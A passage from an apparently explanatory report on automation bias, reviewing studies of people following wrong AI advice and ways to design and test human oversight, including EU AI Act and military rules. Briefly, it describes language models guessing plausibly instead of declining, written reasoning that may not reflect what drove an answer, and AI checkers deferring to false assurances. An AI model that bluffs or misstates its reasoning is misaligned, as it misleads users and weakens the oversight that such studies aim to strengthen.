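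One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), participants who had been right on their own followed the classifier to the wrong side, compared with 29 in which they followed it from the wrong side to the right one. The classifier still reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

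The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the classifier was right, so it is not comparable with the 43% in the first capsule experiment. It may also overstate the classifier's influence. Nobody made the second estimate without help, and a pathologist whose first estimate was close to the 25% threshold might have crossed it anyway.

Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the classifier more when they had to hurry, as the average on a version of the weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rieger and Manzey, by contrast, had found that people relied less on an aid under time pressure.

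*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two experiments that suggest one reason why results differ. Extra time helped people move away from wrong AI predictions when they saw the prediction at the start, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation when they had made their own decision first. Time pressure may therefore make people stick with whichever judgment came first, the AI's or their own. If so, a countdown would have favoured the classifier, because the pathologists could see its figure while making their second estimate.

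### Accuracy when a model guesses

People caught fewer errors from older automation when its accuracy stayed constant. The medical trials do not show whether this holds for AI, because the advice in them contained far more planted errors than a good system should make. Half of the recommendations in one group of the Pakistani trial were wrong. Doctors who see an error only once a month may catch a smaller share of them.

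A language model's accuracy also depends on whether it declines to respond or produces a plausible guess when it lacks an answer.

The effect on a user depends on how much the model knows. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses wrongly on a share g of the remaining questions, then

share of its answers that are wrong = g × (1 − k) ÷ (k + g × (1 − k))

Suppose that two imaginary models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions.

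| | Model that often guesses | Model that seldom guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Guesses wrongly when it does not know** | 50% | 5% |
| **Wrong answers** | 20 | 2 |
| **Questions left unanswered** | 20 | 38 |
| **Share of its answers that are wrong** | 25% | 3% |

A user cannot see this difference in any one answer, because a guess can look the same as a correct answer. In this example, someone who switched from the model that seldom guesses to the one that guesses more, and checked answers the same way as before, would get ten times as many wrong answers.

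The model that seldom guesses leaves nearly twice as many questions unanswered. But when a model declines to answer, users know to look elsewhere, a warning they don't get when it guesses.

### Recommendations and explanations

In older experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and others, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with a language model. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* comes close, with a simulated AI aid for treating injured patients. Its 35 medical providers used one display that brought together the patient's data and another that added recommendations about blood transfusion and brain surgery. Three of the 12 recommendations were wrong, but the researchers planted no errors in the data, so the study cannot show which kind of error does more harm.

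Physicians who helped design the displays worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation on record. The students in the capsule had no such reason to follow bad advice.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated how worried they were about ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the case, they had no AI support, AI notes on the relevant data, an AI prediction of an emergency, or both notes and a prediction. Accurate predictions made the ratings 50% to 60% better at separating urgent patients from others, and the most inaccurate predictions made them more than 100% worse.

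The AI's prediction, shown as a solid red bar, had far more influence than its notes, which had little effect even when they did not support the prediction. This fits the lumberjack effect, because the form of support that helped most when right also did the most damage when wrong.

Written explanations may not help much more. In one set of puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations often agreed with correct answers but recovered from wrong ones less often than with any other format. The differences between formats were not statistically significant. In another study with the same kind of puzzle, adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people more confident but not more accurate.

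*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians resist wrong explanations better than laypeople. But physicians deferred strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that fluency itself causes such deference, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

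### Experienced users

The same review gives figures from the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and others. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
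| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary performance would have missed how differently they handled wrong ones. Even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

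More experienced pathologists also relied less on the classifier. In Rosbach and colleagues' fitted model, the weight of advice was about 0.18 lower for people with over 15 years of experience than for people with under five, although only two participants had under five. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, 66% of tutors' answers were wrong when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people from an online panel. Some of those people would have been wrong without the AI, but a control group that didn't see its suggestions made fewer such errors.

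The online panels used in many AI experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did their own kind of work. Paid volunteers judging whether a stranger will reoffend have little knowledge to check the advice against and little reason to try. However, the mammography experiment shows that experts can also rely too much on automated advice.

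The physicians in Pakistan had training in AI as well as medicine, but errors planted in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the AI training may have helped somewhat. Still, the result is another reason not to credit AI education alone for the West Point cadets' low rate of automation bias.

Experience with the AI itself can have the opposite effect from experience in the job. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* reports an experiment in which over-reliance grew as people kept using an AI that recommended decisions. In the capsule experiment, students who had received 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than students who had received five. The newer result supports the older idea of learned carelessness better than the capsule result did.

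### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It also concludes that evidence of this bias in work with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) has accumulated since January 2025.

Much of the assessment's account of why people follow wrong advice relies on older research, namely Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment from 2000 and Parasuraman and Manzey's review from 2010. For aviation and monitoring tasks, it cites the 2000 experiment and a 2012 review of mainly medical systems. It cites a 2017 review for the statement that the bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability.

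The evidence on AI dates from 2023 to 2025 and includes the mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial. In another experiment, 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort is consistent with the capsule study, where students skipped more checks on faults that were harder to verify.

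Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed during those months. Still, research on pilots' fading skills lacked this kind of evidence.

The assessment's general conclusion is sound for medicine and data labelling, but it does not establish an error rate for operators, pilots or officers who use a language model.

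### Which older findings have researchers repeated?

| Finding with older aids | Result with AI advice |
|---|---|
| **People follow wrong advice, including experts** | Repeated, mainly in medicine |
| **Wrong advice can be worse than none** | Repeated with health professionals |
| **People make too little use of good advice** | Repeated with physicians |
| **Seeing an early error reduces later reliance** | Repeated in a task about kitchen rules |
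| **Time pressure reduces reliance** | Not repeated; pathologists relied more on the AI |
| **A longer run of correct advice does not increase over-reliance** | Not repeated; over-reliance grew with use |
| **More experienced users miss more problems** | Untested; experience reduced a different error, following wrong advice |
| **Constant accuracy makes people miss more errors** | Untested with realistic, rare errors |
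| **Wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information** | Untested in a direct comparison |

The kitchen experiment, which Parakh and Feigh mention, found stronger automation bias in people whose first AI suggestion was correct than in those whose first was wrong. The two failed replications are less conclusive than they look, because the tasks differed in many ways besides the type of aid.

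Researchers have given omission errors little attention in the recent trials, which mostly tested responses to planted wrong answers. A language model can cause omission errors even when no alarm has failed. If a staff officer asks for a summary of 40 intelligence reports and the model leaves out the one that matters, the officer could check every sentence in the summary, find each one true, and still miss the problem.

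## How can human oversight of advisory systems be designed to catch errors?

Whether reviewers catch an error, such as a report missing from a summary, depends on their training, when they see the advice, what they can compare it with and how much time they have. Employers and designers control all of these factors. Researchers have tested several improvements, but seldom with professionals, and they have rarely measured how much good advice people then rejected.

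### Practice with planted errors

Trainers can make an aid fail during practice so that trainees are not surprised when it first fails at work. The best test of this is the second capsule experiment, in which 4.5% of students who had seen an early wrong diagnosis followed a later one, compared with 20% of the others.

Teaching people about automation bias is cheaper but less effective. In Skitka's flight task, students who had learned about the bias and been told to check the automated directives still followed 43% of the false ones. According to the 2003 edition of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors standard, such training may reduce commission errors in new users but is less likely to help experts or prevent omission errors.

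On-screen reminders take even less effort to add. The word "Verify" beside every directive made no measurable difference to Skitka's students. Tesla tried something similar in December 2023, when it recalled two million cars to make driver alerts more prominent, among other changes. US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of its Autopilot system apparently played a role. In their study of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues report that the update came without training and that drivers could ignore its safety features. The regulators opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

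Planted errors take up training time, and they also lower trust. People who trust an aid less may reject more of its good advice. The capsule students lost little because they could settle their doubts by reading the gauges. An analyst who has no comparable way to check may start refusing recommendations. The FAA standard sensibly advises teaching users both where an aid performs well and where it is unreliable.

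### An answer before the advice

Requiring people to answer before they see the advice makes them look at the evidence themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, everyone in the aircraft-identification experiments answered first, and both civilians and cadets still followed some wrong advice. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they do not measure how much answering first helped.

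Software should hide the advice until the user has recorded a first answer. Otherwise users can leave a doubtful case open until the advice appears, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected some radiologists of doing.

Having people answer before they see the aid's advice takes longer, since they must do the whole job before the aid can help. They may also defend the answer they have already given, and a person who always did so would gain nothing from the aid. The hypothetical person in the dot-counting task is right 80% of the time and has an aid that is right 93% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two will disagree in about 24% of cases, and the aid will be right in 77% of those disagreements.

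### Cheaper checks and visible evidence

People check more when checking is easy, as the capsule students did. The FAA standard advises designers to keep the data behind a recommendation visible or within reach. It also advises them to make automated and other cues equally prominent, which the Ohio State display, with its solid red bar, did not do.

People can open the right gauge and still miss what it shows. A display could make the conflict visible by showing the value that the diagnosis implies next to the gauge reading. The Berlin researchers did not test this, but it would address the failure that their recall questions revealed. Such displays take up screen space, and independent evidence may require extra sensors. According to the FAA standard, showing too much information at once makes a display cluttered and hard to search.

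An organisation can also make checking a separate step. The clearest figures on this come from language models rather than people. Liu and Gao asked the models to find security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained false assurances that a necessary safeguard was present, and others contained false alarms that it was missing. Across 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The operators at Halden similarly noticed false crosses but missed false ticks.

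Instructions to the models did not reliably reduce their deference, but verifying each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes had failed helped. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes contained false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance.

These results may not apply to people, but they matter to any organisation that uses one AI system to check another. They also suggest checking the outputs that report no problem, which can take a lot of work. In the earlier example of a fault at one check in 1,000, the alarm was silent at 98,902 of 100,000 checks and missed only one fault. The alarm would be of little use to an operator who investigated every silence.

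### Confidence scores and explanations

If an aid shows a confidence level for each recommendation, people can focus on the doubtful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the aid marks 200 as uncertain, including 40 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only those 200 could catch 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work. The aid would give the other ten errors high confidence, and the reviewer would probably miss them.

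People respond to confidence scores, as the aircrew in the French targeting study did. In the dot-counting task, however, it made little difference whether the aid indicated the strength of its evidence. Most of the work falls to developers, who have to make sure that recommendations marked "90%" are right nine times in ten in the actual workplace. A badly calibrated score would send reviewers to the wrong cases.

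Explanations can make over-reliance worse. According to the research that Liu and Gao review, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the aid's answer easier to verify than the problem is to solve alone. For example, an operator can check "the nitrogen flow is 40% below standard" against a gauge, whereas "the readings resemble earlier blockages" sounds informative but gives the operator nothing to check.

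*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), a draft revision of the automation chapter, recommends giving a rationale partly because users are otherwise likely to distrust the tool. That is a good reason if the tool is right. But an explanation that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce algorithm aversion and increase commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. A language model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its answer.

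### Less advice, clearer responsibility and more time

Designers can also have an aid give only a diagnosis and leave the choice of action to the person. In several older experiments, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, though the capsule experiment did not clearly show this. The drawback is that the person loses the help of correct recommendations, which matters most when time is short.

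For uncertain and risky tasks, the FAA standard allows an aid to suggest a preferred action but not to go further. Cardosi and colleagues propose that aids offer a recommendation whenever it is at least 70% reliable. The evidence for that threshold is weak, and a single figure does not account for how well the operator performs without help.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. This would make it easier to establish afterwards who decided what. It is less likely to prevent errors, given that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. It could even increase errors if disagreeing with the computer seems riskier for a person's career than agreeing with it, as the physicians who worried about their legal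 position seemed to think.

Limits on workload have a more predictable cost, because an employer can calculate the number of reviewers needed:

reviewers needed = (recommendations per day × minutes per check) ÷ minutes each reviewer has for checking

If a system makes 200 recommendations a day and a proper check takes six minutes, checking them all takes 1,200 minutes. If each reviewer has 360 minutes a day for checking, the employer needs four reviewers. With only two, checks can average no more than 3.6 minutes, whatever the instructions require. Cardosi and colleagues say that people rely more on recommendations when their workload is heavy, so the recommendations they get should be few and highly reliable.

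The FAA standard also limits pure monitoring to 20 minutes at a time, citing the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh among its sources. Yet people in that experiment detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task. The result supports relieving monitors of other duties more than it supports a time limit.

Giving reviewers more time will not help if an organisation has decided to accept the errors. Kahn and colleagues write in their West Point study that the first reports of Israeli officers having only seconds to judge each target were likely incorrect. They believe the army's use of the Lavender targeting system reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted.

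### How a remedy can lower accuracy

Any measure that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject good advice. Suppose a remedy halves the share of wrong advice that people follow, from 60% to 30%, but raises the share of right advice that they reject from 2% to 6%. Assume that people who reject wrong advice find the right answer, and that people who reject right advice make a mistake. The results for 1,000 recommendations depend on the aid's accuracy:

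| | 95% accurate aid, before | 95% accurate aid, after | 80% accurate aid, before | 80% accurate aid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice followed** | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 120 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| **Right advice rejected** | 19 of 950 | 57 of 950 | 16 of 800 | 48 of 800 |
| **Total mistakes** | 49 | 72 | 136 | 108 |
| **Correct decisions** | 95.1% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 89.2% |

With the 80% accurate aid, the remedy works. With the 95% accurate aid, it prevents 15 commission errors and causes 38 other mistakes, and people end up less accurate than the aid would be alone. In general, a remedy raises accuracy only if

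(1 − a) × d > a × r

where a is the aid's accuracy, d is the fall in the share of wrong advice that people follow and r is the rise in the share of right advice that they reject. At 95% accuracy, d has to be more than 19 times as large as r. At 99%, it has to be more than 99 times as large. The better the aid, the less extra scepticism people can afford.

The remedy could still be worthwhile with the more accurate aid if following wrong advice is more than about 2.5 times as serious as rejecting correct advice (38 ÷ 15). That is plausible for an air strike on a house, but less so for a collision warning, where ignoring a true alarm may be the worse mistake.

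The trade-off nearly disappears when people can check the advice conclusively. The capsule students checked most diagnoses and still accepted almost all the correct ones, because the gauges confirmed them. The trade-off is most severe when a warning or a reprimand makes people doubt an aid but gives them no better evidence.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables reviewers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output), and override or stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.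 An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 requires less than the evidence suggests is necessary. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the article requires awareness of the bias but does not require fewer errors. Providers may therefore treat it as a duty to put a notice in the manual. In the earlier experiments, neither awareness of the bias nor freedom to overrule the aid was enough to prevent errors. The paper argues that courts should read the article as requiring measures that work, since it also requires oversight to be effective.

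The duty also falls on the provider, although the employer controls workload, staffing and most of the training. A separate article requires employers to assign competent, trained people to oversight but does not mention automation bias. Enforcement would also be hard, because one wrong decision is not enough to prove that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at time stamps for signs of inattention. The Berlin results give some support to using time stamps, since students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply and those who missed it did not.

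Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite error. A provider could comply by making its system express so many doubts that reviewers reject too much of its advice, while the employer and the people affected by the decisions bear the consequences. They also note a gap in the Act. Providers can classify some systems as not high-risk if these do not replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review", an exemption that is sound only if the review works.

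For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second check helps more when the two people's errors are independent. If each person would accept 43% of false matches, both would accept only about 18% if their errors were independent, but the figure could stay close to 43% if they looked at the same misleading screen. Skitka's pairs, who watched the same instruments, did no better than people working alone.

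Military rules are less specific. The Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers advisory systems as well as weapons. Under provision G, states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training can help if it includes system failures, but the provision does not mention them. It also mentions only one of the two errors.

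A UN expert group has spent three years on a text about autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 version under which states should "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That wording is closer to the evidence because it covers detection and correction as well as training. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report, with an agreed set of elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The campaign organisation Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In another UN transcript, Türkiye states that the text's references to human judgment create no new legal standard.

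The UN's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) may not cover advisory systems. It describes weapons that can themselves identify, select and engage a target, which leaves out a system that recommends targets to an officer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways find the same gap in the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons. They propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. On its own, an instruction to do this resembles the one given to Skitka's students, which had little effect.

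The FAA standard is the most practical of these documents, and its later edition, *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016), applies across the agency. Besides advising on displays and training, the 2003 edition requires designers to test automation in failure as well as in normal operation, and to test it with representative users in a realistic setting. These requirements don't specify how many errors users must catch, but together they come close to the test an employer needs. The EU could still adopt something similar, since most technical standards for its AI Act are unfinished. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme for automation bias could be the "gold standard", although they doubt that regulators would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

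### Testing a human reviewer

Before an organisation counts a reviewer as a safeguard, it can plant known errors in the advice and see what happens. It needs three results on comparable cases:

- how often the aid is right alone
- how often people are right without the aid
- how often people are right with the aid, counting both the wrong advice they follow and the right advice they reject

The most important comparison is between the aid with reviewers and the aid alone. In the example with a 95% accurate aid, before the remedy, reviewers caught 20 of the aid's 50 errors in 1,000 cases but also rejected 19 correct recommendations, so they prevented one mistake overall. An organisation with these results could still truthfully report that its reviewers caught 40% of the AI's mistakes.

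The planted errors should resemble the aid's real ones, because reviewers will easily catch an absurd recommendation. Some should be omissions, such as a missing alarm or a summary that leaves out the most important report. They should also be about as rare as real errors. To be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than one error in 20, an organisation would need about 60 planted errors with none missed. That requires 6,000 cases if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, or 200 for each of 30 reviewers, and 60,000 cases if one in 1,000 is wrong. Planting errors more often reduces the number of cases needed but makes reviewers more alert than usual, so the organisation should treat the result as the best it can expect in normal work.

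The test works only where the right answer is known. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% threshold for fairness, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. Nobody could mark a reviewer right or wrong on that case until they had settled what fairness requires.

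An organisation can keep planting errors once the system is in use, provided that someone removes them before they cause harm. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A power plant or an air-defence unit should use a simulator or recorded cases instead. The organisation should repeat the test when the developer updates the model, and again after reviewers have worked with the system for some months.

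If reviewers using an automated aid do no better in tests than the aid alone, with each kind of mistake weighted by its seriousness, the organisation should not count them as a safeguard against the aid's errors. It could give them independent evidence, more time or fewer cases, and then test them again. Until they do better than the aid alone, the organisation needs another safeguard, such as a separate sensor that blocks dangerous actions.
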